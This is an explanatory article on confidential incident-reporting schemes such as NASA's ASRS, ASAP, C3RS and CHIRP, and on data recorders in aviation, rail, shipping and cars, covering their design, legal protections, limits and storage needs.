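# Confidential incident reporting and independent data recorders in safety-critical industries, and their use for AI

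## What confidential reports and data recorders each contribute

Safety-critical industries learn about their failures mainly from reports by the people involved and from data recorders. Pilots, train drivers, ships' officers and surgeons describe what went wrong, often on the promise that their names will be kept confidential. Recorders fitted to the aircraft, train or ship store what the machine did and sometimes what its crew said. Commercial aviation has relied on both since the 1970s, and other industries have modelled reporting schemes on aviation's.

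### TWA Flight 514 and the start of confidential reporting

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 bound for Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into Mount Weather in Virginia, about 25 nautical miles short of the runway, killing all 92 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reconstructs the descent in *Boeing 727-231*. A controller cleared the flight for its approach while it was still 44 nautical miles out. The crew thought this meant they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, the lowest altitude in the side view on their chart. The overhead view on the same chart gave 3,400 feet for the stretch they were flying.

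About six weeks before TWA Flight 514 crashed, a United Airlines crew made the same descent on the same approach and landed safely. They went over the flight afterwards, realised how low they had been, and reported it to the company's new anonymous reporting programme. United investigated, spoke to the FAA's staff in the Dulles tower and sent a notice only to its own pilots, warning them that "cleared for the approach" generally left the crew on their own. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, called it "most unfortunate" that uninhibited reporting had not spread the message more widely. US Deadly Events, in *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA — 92*, reprints that passage with long extracts from the Board's report.

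Accounts differ on whether United's warning reached the FAA. According to the FAA, the airline saw no need to contact the agency or send it recommendations. NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), an anniversary newsletter, says the FAA was notified. Both could be right, since United did speak to the tower. United also secured a local change, under which controllers would give this clearance at about 30 nautical miles and watch the flight on radar unless more urgent duties prevented it. TWA 514 had received its clearance at 44 nautical miles. The NTSB found, according to extracts in US Deadly Events, that the US Air Force and TWA had both told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase. Those who knew about the ambiguity had no accepted way to pass one crew's discovery quickly to every other crew, and the FAA had not acted on the warnings it did have.

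The FAA announced a confidential, non-punitive reporting programme in May 1975 and chose NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to run it that August. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), began operating in April 1976. According to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, NASA got the job partly because the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the regulator could not be the one to receive the reports.

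### Where crash recorders came from

Crash recorders have a longer history. Grossi (2006), in *Aviation Recorder Overview*, traces the American demand for them to a series of airline crashes in the early 1940s. Regulators issued and withdrew a rule twice, in 1944 and 1948, because nobody could supply a suitable device. A lasting rule came in 1957. Two Comets, the first jet airliners, crashed in India and Pakistan in 1953, and two more fell into the sea off Italy the next year, according to Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder*. David Warren, an Australian fuel chemist, sat on a committee looking into Comet crashes and had seen a pocket sound recorder at a trade fair. He reasoned that if a passenger had been using one, investigators might have played it back and learned the cause. Pilots disliked his proposal because they feared it would be used to spy on them, according to Imperial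 College London's *Obituary* of Warren. His team had a demonstration model by 1957. After an unexplained crash at Mackay in 1960, Australia became the first country to make cockpit voice recording compulsory, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder*. Investigators did solve the Comet crashes without a recorder, but they needed extensive ground testing to identify metal fatigue as the cause, as Museums Victoria notes.

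### The vocabulary of reporting

An incident is an unintended event that harmed people, property or systems, or that breached a safety limit. The most serious incidents are called accidents, which the law defines separately in each sector. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Everyday usage is looser. United's October flight was an incident under this definition because it went below a published minimum altitude, but the FAA calls it a near miss because the aircraft hit nothing.

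BAAI's *IMPORTANT DEFINITIONS TAKEN FROM ICAO ANNEX 13* reproduces the International Civil Aviation Organization's definitions. An incident is any occurrence short of an accident that affects or could affect safety, which includes near misses. A serious incident is one in which an accident nearly happened. The British guidance *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004) lists examples, including a flight that only marginally avoids hitting the ground. A note in the ICAO definitions says that accidents and serious incidents differ "only in the result", which is a strong reason to collect near misses. If luck alone separated United's crew from TWA's, the United event offered nearly the same lesson without any deaths.

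The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it but keeps the name from everyone else, whereas an anonymous report hides the name from the recipient too. Nobody can call an anonymous reporter back to clear up a doubtful detail, a drawback that *National Confidential Reporting Schemes* lists first, though anonymity may seem safer to a nervous employee. Confidential schemes usually remove identifying details from a report before passing it on. This is usually called de-identification, but European law calls it "anonymisation", which is easily confused with anonymous reporting.

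Reporting can also be voluntary, as in ASRS, or mandatory. The European Union has both kinds under Regulation 376/2014, reproduced in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022). The regulation lists the types of event that must be reported, from fuel problems to near collisions, and the people who must report them, including captains, maintenance engineers and air traffic controllers. Its sole stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Even when reporting is mandatory, employers and authorities must protect the identity of the reporter and of anyone the report mentions.

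These protections rest on just culture, the practice of not punishing honest error while still punishing recklessness and intent. The regulation protects front-line staff from punishment for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. In a review five years after the regulation took effect, the European Commission credited it with more and better reports but singled out the just-culture provisions as hard to implement. Someone has to decide afterwards whether an act was an honest error or a punishable one, and that person often works for the employer or the regulator.

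### What each source can show

The two Dulles flights allow an unusually direct comparison because the United flight left a report and TWA 514 left recordings. TWA 514's flight data recorder showed an almost steady descent from 7,000 feet to about 1,750. Its cockpit voice recorder captured the captain saying "Eighteen hundred is the bottom" and, later, the crew noticing the 3,400-foot figure and persuading themselves to disregard it. No survivor could have given the order of events so exactly. But investigators could work out what the crew believed only because the crew happened to think aloud. If they had been silent, the recorders would have shown a smooth descent into a mountain but not the reason for it. The United pilots were alive to explain that they had thought the clearance let them descend immediately.

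NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues for asking people why they did what they did, and promising confidentiality so that they will answer. People may also talk more freely about incidents that caused no damage than about accidents. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* observes that most incidents create no legal liability, so the fear of lawsuits that accompanies an accident is usually absent.

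*Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a handbook chapter, quotes an ASRS report from a pilot who landed with the wheels up. A flight data recorder could have stored the position of the landing gear, and a voice recorder might have picked up the warning horn, but neither would have explained why the pilot didn't respond to it. The pilot reported that new noise-cancelling headsets had masked the horn, which three people confirmed in a test on the ground. The report also has the typical weakness of first-hand accounts. The pilot recommended taking one earpiece off for landing, which helps only the pilot who does it and leaves the badly matched headset on the market. A pilot writing to CHIRP, the British counterpart of ASRS, condemned half-worn headsets as a significant risk.

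Reports are also selective, and nobody can be sure how selective. The chapter gives American railway figures for 1997 to 2000: 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries among employees on duty, and 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries among contractors. That is about 284 injuries per death among employees and about 47 among contractors (the chapter prints 77, which doesn't match its own counts). Contractors may do more dangerous work, or they may equally be leaving injuries unreported, and we can't tell which from the figures. A count of reports is therefore not a reliable measure of how often events happen.

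Minor events also don't reliably mirror major ones. Wright, a researcher whose work the chapter summarises, studied 165 reports to CIRAS, a confidential scheme on Scottish railways, and separated the causes of near misses from those of unsafe acts such as breaking a braking procedure. Technical faults made up about 21% of the causes of near misses and 1% of the causes of unsafe acts. Organisational and managerial causes made up 30% for near misses and 54% for unsafe acts. This is one small study of one railway, but it gives some reason to doubt the common iceberg model, in which the small events at the bottom are accidents in miniature.

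Recorder data is not distorted by faulty memory or self-protection, as a person's report can be, but it includes only what somebody decided in advance to store. The first American flight recorders stored only altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration over time. Grossi judged that investigators could at best learn from them what had happened, with little certainty about why. The list of recorded quantities grew after two fatal Boeing 737 crashes, at Colorado Springs and near Pittsburgh, when the NTSB asked for recorders that would also store the pilots' control inputs and the resulting movements of the control surfaces.

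How long a recorder keeps its data matters as much as which quantities it records. A serious crash usually cuts the power, which stops the voice recorder and preserves the recording, but after a lesser event the aircraft keeps running and the recorder overwrites the evidence. *A Boost for CVRs* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that the NTSB cited nearly three dozen events in which a two-hour voice recording was too short. One reason, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, is that people sometimes report an event late, and nobody has acted to save the data by then. Saving the recording of a near miss therefore depends on a report, because until someone makes one, nobody knows there is anything to save.

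### Four meanings of "independent"

An independent recorder keeps working when the system it records fails, and the people it records cannot alter it. People also use "independent" to describe the party that holds the data and the party that reads it. A recorder can be independent in one of these senses but not another, so it helps to distinguish them.

Colbert explains in *Flight recorders* that a flight recorder normally runs until the aircraft's electrical power fails or is switched off. On Swissair Flight 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998 after the crew reported smoke, both recorders stopped nearly six minutes before the aircraft hit the water. In response, American and Canadian investigators recommended a voice recorder with its own ten-minute power supply.

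A recorder can survive a crash and still be open to tampering if it has an erase function. When a TWA 727 dived out of control near Saginaw, Michigan, and made an emergency landing, investigators found that the cockpit voice tape had been bulk-erased. The NTSB accused the captain of erasing it. According to FlightGlobal, the agency did so without checking the erase mechanism or how it behaved in a badly damaged aircraft, and the pilots' union charged that the accusation had biased the whole investigation. An erase function also leaves an innocent crew unable to prove that they did not use it.

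The custodian is the party that physically holds the recordings and controls access to them. This is normally the airline, but after a US accident it is the investigator. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* describes how staff take both devices straight from the site to the agency's headquarters in Washington.

Yet another party may analyse the data. When a Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand in 1991, fire destroyed the tape in the flight data recorder. Investigators turned to memory chips in the engine control units, which were designed for maintenance. The chips held fault messages from 95 flights, along with altitude, airspeed and thrust values that investigators could use in place of the lost recording. Grossi relates that investigators had to take the units to their manufacturer's plant and read them with its proprietary software. The evidence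 was good, but reading it required the help of a company with an interest in the result.

### The two sources in six industries

ASRS has had many imitators. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* describes CHIRP, which covers British aviation and shipping, and an international group that countries with aviation schemes formed in 1988. But a European network for sharing confidential aviation reports closed in 1999 after seven years because parts of the industry would not support it, according to *Motivations for Incident Reporting*.

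| Sector | Reporting channel | Recorder | Weak or missing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ASRS (US), CHIRP (UK), with mandatory schemes alongside | Flight data and cockpit voice recorders on airliners | Recorder, on many small aircraft |
| Rail | CIRAS (UK) | Event recorders that log speed and braking | Reporting, on railways outside any scheme |
| Shipping | CHIRP's maritime programme (UK) | Voyage data recorders on passenger ships and larger cargo ships | Recorder, on small vessels |
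| Road vehicles | No established confidential channel for ordinary drivers | Event data recorders that keep the seconds around a crash | Reporting |
| Surgery | CORESS (UK) | Video and equipment data in some operating theatres | Recorder |
| Nuclear power | Mandatory event reports from plant operators to regulators | Plant computers that log process data | Recorder: the operator holds the logs |

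A driver who almost hits a cyclist has nobody to report it to, and the car may store nothing because no crash triggered its recorder. By contrast, a surgeon who almost cuts the wrong vessel can report it confidentially to CORESS, but most hospitals have no recording to check the account against. Nuclear plants record plenty of data, but who should hold it remains an open question because the company under investigation keeps the logs.

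## How to run a confidential reporting channel

### One report's path through ASRS

Suppose a private pilot flying near Washington mishears a controller, thinks they have permission to enter the controlled airspace around Baltimore's airport, and cuts across its edge. No other aircraft is near, but the pilot has still broken the rules. NASA reminded readers of its safety bulletin in 2018 that any unauthorised entry is a violation.

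This flight is fictional, but pilots do make this mistake. In the aviation forum thread *IFR Clearance miscommuncation*, a pilot described mishearing a controller in the same area and deviating as a result. Pilots sometimes hear what they expect to hear, according to NASA's *Classic Traps* (2006). One pilot quoted there was used to controllers automatically clearing the aircraft through all the airspace in the area. Controllers in another part of the state didn't do this, so the pilot entered a tower's airspace unannounced and had to turn away from another aircraft.

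The Baltimore pilot spends about half an hour filling in a form, either online or on postage-free paper. More than 99% of reports now arrive electronically, according to NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement*, which justifies the paperwork to the White House budget office. An identification strip at the top of the form has the pilot's name and address, and the rest of the form is the pilot's account.

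NASA date-stamps each report, and two analysts read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let them hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline. They first decide how much work to put into the report. NASA records a broad category for every report but codes only some in detail. It received 408 reports per working day in 2023, so a routine airspace report with no new hazard may get only the broad category.

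If the controller has also filed a report, the analysts combine the two into one record. NASA's 2018 bulletin includes a pair of reports from two controllers who handled the same conflict, each of whom knew only part of what had gone wrong. The tower controller was busy with two other aircraft that had drifted too close together. The approach controller wrote that nobody had warned the arriving crew about an intruder aircraft below them.

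An analyst may also phone the reporter to clear up a doubtful point. For example, an analyst could usefully ask the Baltimore pilot which words the controller used and whether the pilot read them back. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof that the pilot filed, and keeps no copy. After that, analysts can no longer call the reporter, and lawyers cannot get the name from NASA's files. Staff remove anything else that might identify the people involved, then destroy the original report. Published accounts often use "ZZZ" for an airport and "Aircraft X" for a flight.

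When a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, ASRS sends an alert to whoever has the authority to fix it. Urgent alerts go out as Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones as For Your Information notices, and ASRS also raises some in a monthly teleconference with the FAA. NASA cannot order anyone to act on them. In 2023 one notice was about taxiway markings at Los Angeles, and the airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another was about a holding pattern whose direction differed between two charts, and the FAA agreed to correct the charts. Most reports do not lead to an alert. In June 2026 ASRS received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026).

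Fully coded reports enter a public database, which users have searched more than 420,000 times since 2006. A few also appear in the monthly bulletin, CALLBACK, whose August 2026 issue has a case much like the Baltimore one. A private pilot flying up the Californian coast called the approach controllers at least four times and got no answer. The pilot descended to pass under the outer ring of Monterey's airspace, turned to stay within gliding distance of land, and ended up half a mile inside the core area for about a minute. Radar could have shown the incursion, but not why the pilot turned or that radio reception south of Carmel had been poor for years. The pilot proposed improving reception with a transceiver on a ridge. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that ASRS does not verify any of the reports.

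### What protection the pilot gets

A US pilot who reports to ASRS has two protections, which are easy to confuse. One is an FAA regulation, *14 C.F.R. § 91.25*, which bars the FAA from using a report sent to NASA, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action. The only exceptions are accidents and criminal offences, which the programme excludes entirely.

The regulation bars the FAA from using the report in a case, but the agency can still bring the case with other evidence. If the Baltimore controller tells the FAA about the flight, the agency can rely on the controller's account and the radar data. Air Facts, a pilots' magazine, notes that the FAA usually has such information from other sources when it investigates.

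The other protection comes from an advisory circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may still find that the pilot committed a violation, but it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709 that discloses a lack of qualification or competency.
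3. No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the five years before the event.
4. The person proves that they completed the report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

The pilot uses the returned strip to prove that the last condition was met. A pilot who learns of the incursion only when a controller telephones may have more than ten days from the flight to report it, but the FAA could argue that the pilot "should have been aware" sooner. An early FAA form for the programme allowed only five days.

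The two protections treat deliberate acts differently. A pilot who knowingly cut through the airspace loses the waiver, but the regulation still bars the FAA from using the report. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name included. A pilot who has damaged an aircraft therefore has to be sure before filing that the event was not legally an accident.

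The waiver gives pilots limited protection, though Shackelford, an aviation law firm, complains that some regard the form as a "get out of jail free" card. Even when the FAA waives the penalty, the finding of violation stands, and the pilot can't get another waiver for five years. Filing a report doesn't alone affect eligibility, so pilots may report as often as they like. The waiver also doesn't mention certificate revocation or action by an employer. The FAA can revise an advisory circular, which states that it lacks the force of law, more easily than a regulation.

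### How other schemes are designed

The airline counterpart of ASRS is the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Each company sets up its own program under a written agreement with the FAA and usually a union. The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) serves American railways. US hospitals and clinicians report medical errors to patient safety organisations.

| Scheme | Who runs it | What people report | Main protection | Who sees the name |
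|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA, with FAA funding | Any aviation incident or hazard, except accidents and crimes | FAA cannot use the report and may waive the penalty | NASA staff, until they return the strip |
| ASAP | The employer, with a joint committee | Safety events at one company | No FAA action on accepted reports | Programme manager, and often the committee |
| C3RS | NASA, for the railway regulator | Close calls at participating railroads | No fines, certificate action or employer discipline | NASA staff |
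| CHIRP | An independent charity | Safety concerns in aviation and shipping | Confidentiality | CHIRP staff |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Employers and national authorities | Listed events by law, others voluntarily | Limits on punishment by employer and state | Designated staff at the employer or authority |
| US patient safety organisations | Bodies listed by a federal health agency | Errors and near misses in care | Legal privilege for the information | The hospital and often the organisation |

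The choice of host comes first because it determines whom reporters have to trust. NASA told the budget office that the rail regulator, like the FAA, chose NASA as a trusted third party. NASA has no power to punish pilots or train drivers. Its independence is limited, though, because it depends on the FAA for money and the FAA grants the waiver. The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had breached ASRS's confidentiality under NASA's management.

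NASA puts the cost of its processing contract at roughly $3 million a year for each of the two programmes. It expects about 126,000 ASRS reports a year and 4,000 from railways, which works out at about $24 and $750 per report. Much of the gap is probably due to fixed costs and to airlines collecting 107,100 of the ASRS reports themselves and forwarding them electronically. A new scheme in a small industry is likely to have a cost per report closer to the railway programme's.

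Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a committee with one member each from management, the employees' side and the FAA decides whether to accept an ASAP report and what should follow. The committee works by consensus, which means that each member can accept the result as being in the interest of safety, even if they don't like it. When they can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA member decides alone. The FAA also warns that a programme will ultimately fail if managers don't let their representatives use their own judgement in committee.

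The FAA takes no action against someone whose report is accepted, but the reporter may have to do extra training or accept counselling. The company keeps this out of official training records and personnel files. A reporter who doesn't complete it loses the programme's protection, and the case goes to an FAA office. The case also goes there if the committee rejects the report, and Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, warns that the reporter could then face enforcement. Congress reduced that risk in 2018. Under the section reprinted in the FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*, the committee must presume that a voluntary safety report qualifies, though it can still conclude otherwise after review.

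If an airline crew, rather than the private pilot, had clipped the Baltimore airspace, one pilot's ASAP report could expose the other. If the first officer files a report and the captain doesn't, the committee may invite the captain to file one. If the captain ignores the invitation, the possible violation goes to the FAA for investigation. ASRS avoids this by deleting the names of everyone in the report, not only the author's. But the ASAP committee can act on the individual case by interviewing the crew, retraining them, and asking the airline to change a procedure. The airline may refuse, but the programme manager must record the refusal and the reason.

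NASA hosts C3RS, and the Federal Railroad Administration signs a memorandum with each participating railway. The memoranda protect drivers from discipline by their employer, as well as from fines and action against their certificates. The ASRS waiver does not cover employer discipline, which may be the greater threat to a train driver. The weakness of C3RS is that drivers whose railway has not signed do not have this protection.

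CHIRP, which began in 1982, offers less to a reporter who fears punishment because it is a charity and cannot waive a regulator's penalty. It depends instead on keeping reporters' names secret and on their wish to see a problem fixed. The lack of immunity may filter out people who report only to protect themselves, but it may also deter those with the most to confess.

Regulation 376/2014 requires a captain or maintenance engineer to report a listed event within 72 hours, and the employer has another 72 to pass the report to the national authority. Subject to national criminal law, the state may not start proceedings over an inadvertent infringement that it learned of only through the report. Here too, the protection is weaker if the state has a separate source of information. People may still not report an event, since often nobody else saw what happened.

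A surgeon may worry less about the regulator than about a malpractice suit. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created the American patient safety organisations, lets a hospital prepare a privileged analysis of a mishap for one of them. A patient's lawyer generally can't obtain this analysis, but the patient's medical record stays available to the court. ASAP reports are less firmly protected, and US courts have sometimes ordered airlines to hand them over.

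Ascheme also has to define what is reportable. The European regulation lists the events that people must report, which lets an authority check for gaps, but such a list covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. ASRS invites reports of any actual or potential deficiency, and so receives many that contain nothing new. A new scheme can reasonably require reports of a short list of serious events and accept voluntary reports of anything else.

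### What Barach and Small found in other industries

These schemes developed separately, but the successful ones have features in common. In *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, Barach and Small (2000) looked for lessons that hospitals could take from other industries. They searched the literature from 1966 to 1999, interviewed the directors of reporting systems, and reviewed 25 systems in aviation, nuclear power, petrochemicals and steel. Of the 12 they describe in detail, ten were confidential and two anonymous. The federal government had mandated and set up seven, though participation was voluntary. All 12 asked for a written account, not just ticked boxes. Most gave feedback to the people they served, and some offered legal immunity for prompt reports.

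They concluded that six things matter:

- immunity, as far as practical
- confidentiality, or data that nobody can trace to a person, institution or time
- collection and analysis by independent experts from the same profession
- rapid, meaningful feedback
- ease of reporting
- sustained support from leaders

Against these they set the reasons for silence: extra work, scepticism, lack of trust, fear of reprisal, and the belief that reporting achieves nothing.

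The list is sensible, and ASRS fits it well, but the evidence for it is weaker than its frequent repetition in safety circles might suggest. Barach and Small call their findings preliminary. They did not compare systems that had a feature with systems that lacked it, and much of their evidence of success came from the people who ran the schemes. It is also unclear which systems they studied. The box meant to list the 12 systems contains 16 names, and one of them, HFACS, is a method for classifying human error rather than a channel for reporting it. They also write that ASRS had saved all of its 500,000 reports in full, whereas NASA's briefing describes destroying the originals. Practice may have changed, or they may have meant the text without the identities.

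Barach and Small prefer confidential reports to anonymous ones, but they say a new scheme may need to accept anonymous reports until people trust it and see results. ASRS did not need to, because it had NASA's reputation and the FAA's waiver from the start. A company that sets up a channel after punishing somebody for speaking out has no such reputation or waiver to offer, so it may need to accept anonymous reports at first.

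### How channels fail

Removing a reporter's name does not always hide who they are. In the August 2026 CALLBACK, a radar controller describes a near-collision on the approach to Teterboro, an airport near New York. The account names the approach and repeats what the tower controller shouted down the landline, so anyone who worked that shift could probably identify the author. Replacing "Teterboro" with "ZZZ" would have protected the controller better, but readers would not have learned which approach was dangerous, and the controller was begging for someone to fix it. This conflict gets worse when fewer people could have written the report. A hospital may have only one anaesthetist on duty at night, and removing the date, the operation and the place to protect them may leave nothing useful in the report.

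A partial solution is to give different readers different versions of the report. The organisation that must repair the fault gets the location, while the public gets the general lesson. This works only if the reporter doesn't fear that organisation. If they do, the analyst should ask them before sending it anything. ASRS can ask only before it returns the identification strip with the reporter's contact details.

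The Teterboro controller added that "Controllers have been screaming about this for years." People who report the same hazard repeatedly and see no change have good reason to stop. ASRS is poorly placed to reassure them, because NASA can't contact a reporter once the strip has gone. It can only respond to everyone at once, through alerts, the database and the bulletin. In 2025 NASA asked the public about the two programmes and received 640 comments. Most praised the programmes, but some asked NASA to identify trends in the database and explain better how reports feed back into pilots' briefings. An ASAP reporter can ask the programme manager what happened to a report. European employers must regularly tell their staff how they have followed up events that led to action. A good minimum for a new channel would be to acknowledge each report and tell the reporter what was decided and why, even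 when the decision is to do nothing.

Withdrawing protection from reporters probably does the most damage, but the evidence is thin. NASA told the budget office that removing the protections would cause a significant loss of safety data. The forecast is believable, but NASA wanted its programme renewed. Barach and Small report that breakdowns of trust in aviation coincided with notable drops in reporting, but they give no figures. Staff may also stop believing in the protection while the written rules stay the same, for example if a committee rejects a report for a reason they consider unfair, or a manager lets slip who wrote one.

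Too much protection encourages people to file just to get the receipt. Aviation Safety's *Busting the Bravo* describes a pilot who clipped the airspace around a major airport and apologised. The controller told him not to worry, but he filed with ASRS anyway, "just in case someone changed their mind." Such reports can still be useful. If twenty pilots mishear the same instruction in the same place, the instruction is probably at fault, whatever their motives for filing. But these reports over-represent mistakes that a controller or a radar screen could have caught, because a pilot who made a dangerous error that nobody noticed has much less to gain from a receipt. A short form filled in for legal cover may also leave out why the pilot did it, which is what analysts most need to know. The telephone callback can recover some of that.

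Analysts need time to make these judgements. In 2025, one commenter suggested that NASA use large language models to summarise reports and interpret the safety issues in them. Another warned that any automated processing would probably harm safety if it couldn't guarantee anonymity. NASA said it was considering better processing techniques, if resources allowed.

### Why report counts cannot give incident rates

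ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In June 2026 it received 11,992, including 5,792 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 2,022 from flight attendants, 1,896 from general aviation pilots (who include private flyers), 432 from controllers and 289 from mechanics.

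In its early days the programme received about 400 reports a month. That number has since grown about thirtyfold, partly because airlines began forwarding their own reports in bulk and online filing arrived in 2006. The yearly total fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the American fleet. Neither change shows whether a given flight was more or less likely to go wrong.

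The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

*reports = events × share of events that anyone reports × reports per reported event*

A scheme observes the left-hand side, the number of reports, and can estimate the last term, the number of reports per reported event, by matching reports that describe the same event. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs ASAP for charter and business operators, counted 2,079 reports on 1,458 events in 2025 (*2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*), or about 1.4 reports per event. However many reports it receives, a scheme cannot separate the number of events from the share that people report.

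The foundation's own figures show why a change in report counts is hard to interpret. Monthly reports fell 30%, from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, according to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). Events might have fallen by 30%, or they might have stayed level while the share that people reported fell from, say, 50% to 35%. The foundation listed winter weather, holiday traffic, better training and lower participation as possible causes. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, thought lower participation was perhaps the most likely because ASRS volumes had stayed high. That comparison is weak, since airline crews send much of what ASRS receives and their reporting habits are a poor guide to those of charter pilots.

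By the end of the year, the foundation was calling the lower annual volume an encouraging sign of effective safety measures and promising to watch for "Reporting Fatigue", but the counts support neither explanation. If both documents count reports the same way, there were 1,007 in the second half of 2025, or about 168 a month, so volume had already recovered from its June low.

Comparisons between groups fail for the same reason. General aviation pilots sent about 53,000 reports over three years, 16% of the ASRS total, according to NASA's *A General Aviation Snapshot* (2025). Their smaller share doesn't show that they are safer than airline crews, because airline crews fly far more and their employers forward their reports. Rewarding a department for a low count is also risky, because the easiest way to achieve one is to stop reporting.

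A count of reports gives a minimum number of events, provided analysts have matched the duplicates and the accounts are true. For many purposes one report is enough. The FAA corrected the two holding-pattern charts without needing to know how many pilots they had confused. But learning how often something happens requires examining every flight, or a fair sample, including flights on which the crew noticed nothing.

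## What a recorder must capture and survive

A flight data recorder runs on every flight, so it can provide a representative sample, which voluntary reports cannot. Its usefulness depends on what engineers and regulators chose to store, often years earlier. It is sensible for them to base that choice on what an investigator will want to know.

In July 2017 a controller cleared an Air Canada Airbus A320 to land at San Francisco, but the crew lined up with a taxiway beside the runway. The aircraft descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft on the taxiway before it began to climb. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the rule that eventually followed, reports that the voice recorder had overwritten the approach before Air Canada's officials learned how serious the event was. The NTSB still identified several safety problems, but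 it had no direct evidence of how the crew made their decisions or what they thought they were looking at.

An investigator of that flight would ask five things, and each leads to a technical requirement.

| Question | What the recorder needs |
|---|---|
| What state was the system in? | Enough parameters, sampled often enough |
| What was it told? | Commands and inputs, stored separately from the response |
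| What did it do? | Measured movement, speed and position |
| What did the operator see and do? | Control inputs, sound, and possibly images |
| In what order? | One clock, or a way to align several |

The other requirements come from the circumstances in which someone will need the recording. The machine may have lost power, burned or sunk, or it may have kept running for hours while new data overwrote the old. People who did not build the recorder may also have to read the recording.

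### Parameters and sampling rates

US regulations require flight recorders to store 88 parameters on airliners built since August 2002, and a few more on later ones. These include both the pilots' control inputs and the movement of the control surfaces, as the NTSB asked after the two Boeing 737 crashes. If a recorder stores only the rudder's position, investigators can't tell whether the pilot pushed the wrong pedal or the rudder moved by itself. Ships' voyage data recorders also store both the rudder order and the rudder's response.

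Appendix M of the US airline rules (14 CFR Part 121) sets a range, accuracy, resolution and recording interval for each parameter. Recorders must sample altitude and airspeed once a second, and vertical acceleration eight times a second because the jolt of a hard landing lasts only a fraction of a second. As a rule of thumb, tracing an oscillation takes more than two samples per cycle, so eight samples a second can follow vibrations below four cycles a second. Faster vibrations will be missing from the record or will appear as slower ones that never happened.

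Car recorders have sampled data much less often. Under the US rule, 49 CFR Part 563, an event data recorder stores speed, throttle and brake use twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. A car at 100 km/h travels almost 14 metres between samples, enough for a driver to brake, release the pedal and brake again without the recorder capturing it. In December 2024 the US road-safety regulator extended the requirement for future vehicles to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, which cuts the gap to less than three metres. Part 563 applies only if a manufacturer chooses to fit a recorder, whereas the European Union requires recorders in new cars. These must meet UN Regulation 160, which also requires five seconds of data before the crash.

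US locomotive recorders, required on trains that run faster than 30 mph, store data including speed, time, distance, throttle position, brake applications and signal indications in the cab. They also store safety-critical messages sent from the train control system to the driver's display, which gives investigators a direct record of what the operator was told that many other recorders lack.

Investigators find it harder to establish what the operator saw. A cockpit voice recorder helps because one of its microphones, mounted above the pilots, picks up other sounds on the flight deck as well as voices. According to the FAA, investigators can use engine noise, stall warnings and the clicks of switches to work out engine speed, system failures and the time of particular events. But sound cannot show what was on a silent display or where a pilot was looking.

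Cameras could fill part of that gap, but an FAA advisory committee disagreed about them. The FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025) opposes requiring cockpit cameras in airline and charter operations. In the same report, the committee's helicopter group recommends cameras and audio recording in every charter helicopter. These recommendations conflict for charter helicopters, so the FAA will have to choose between them.

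Besides raising privacy objections to cameras, the committee cites research by the British regulator which found that people perform complex tasks worse when they are watched. The research also warned that images are easy to misread on their own, and so persuasive that the viewer may not notice the mistake. The research favoured forward-facing cameras because cameras facing the crew felt intrusive and added nothing useful about their behaviour. By contrast, a 2023 US federal rule requires passenger railways to have both inward- and outward-facing cameras in their lead locomotives and to keep the last 12 hours of footage.

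### How much storage this takes

Storing all this takes little memory. In the usual airliner format, a unit collects readings from the sensors and sends the recorder a fixed number of 12-bit "words" each second. A 12-bit word can take 4,096 values. If one word covered altitudes from zero to 50,000 feet, each step would be about 12 feet, so altitude often takes more than one word. An on/off signal, such as whether the landing gear is down, needs only one bit.

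A fast modern stream has 1,024 words a second. Over 25 hours, the standard duration for flight data, the sum is:

*1,024 words × 12 bits = 12,288 bits, or 1,536 bytes, per second*

*1,536 bytes × 90,000 seconds = 138,240,000 bytes, or about 138 MB*

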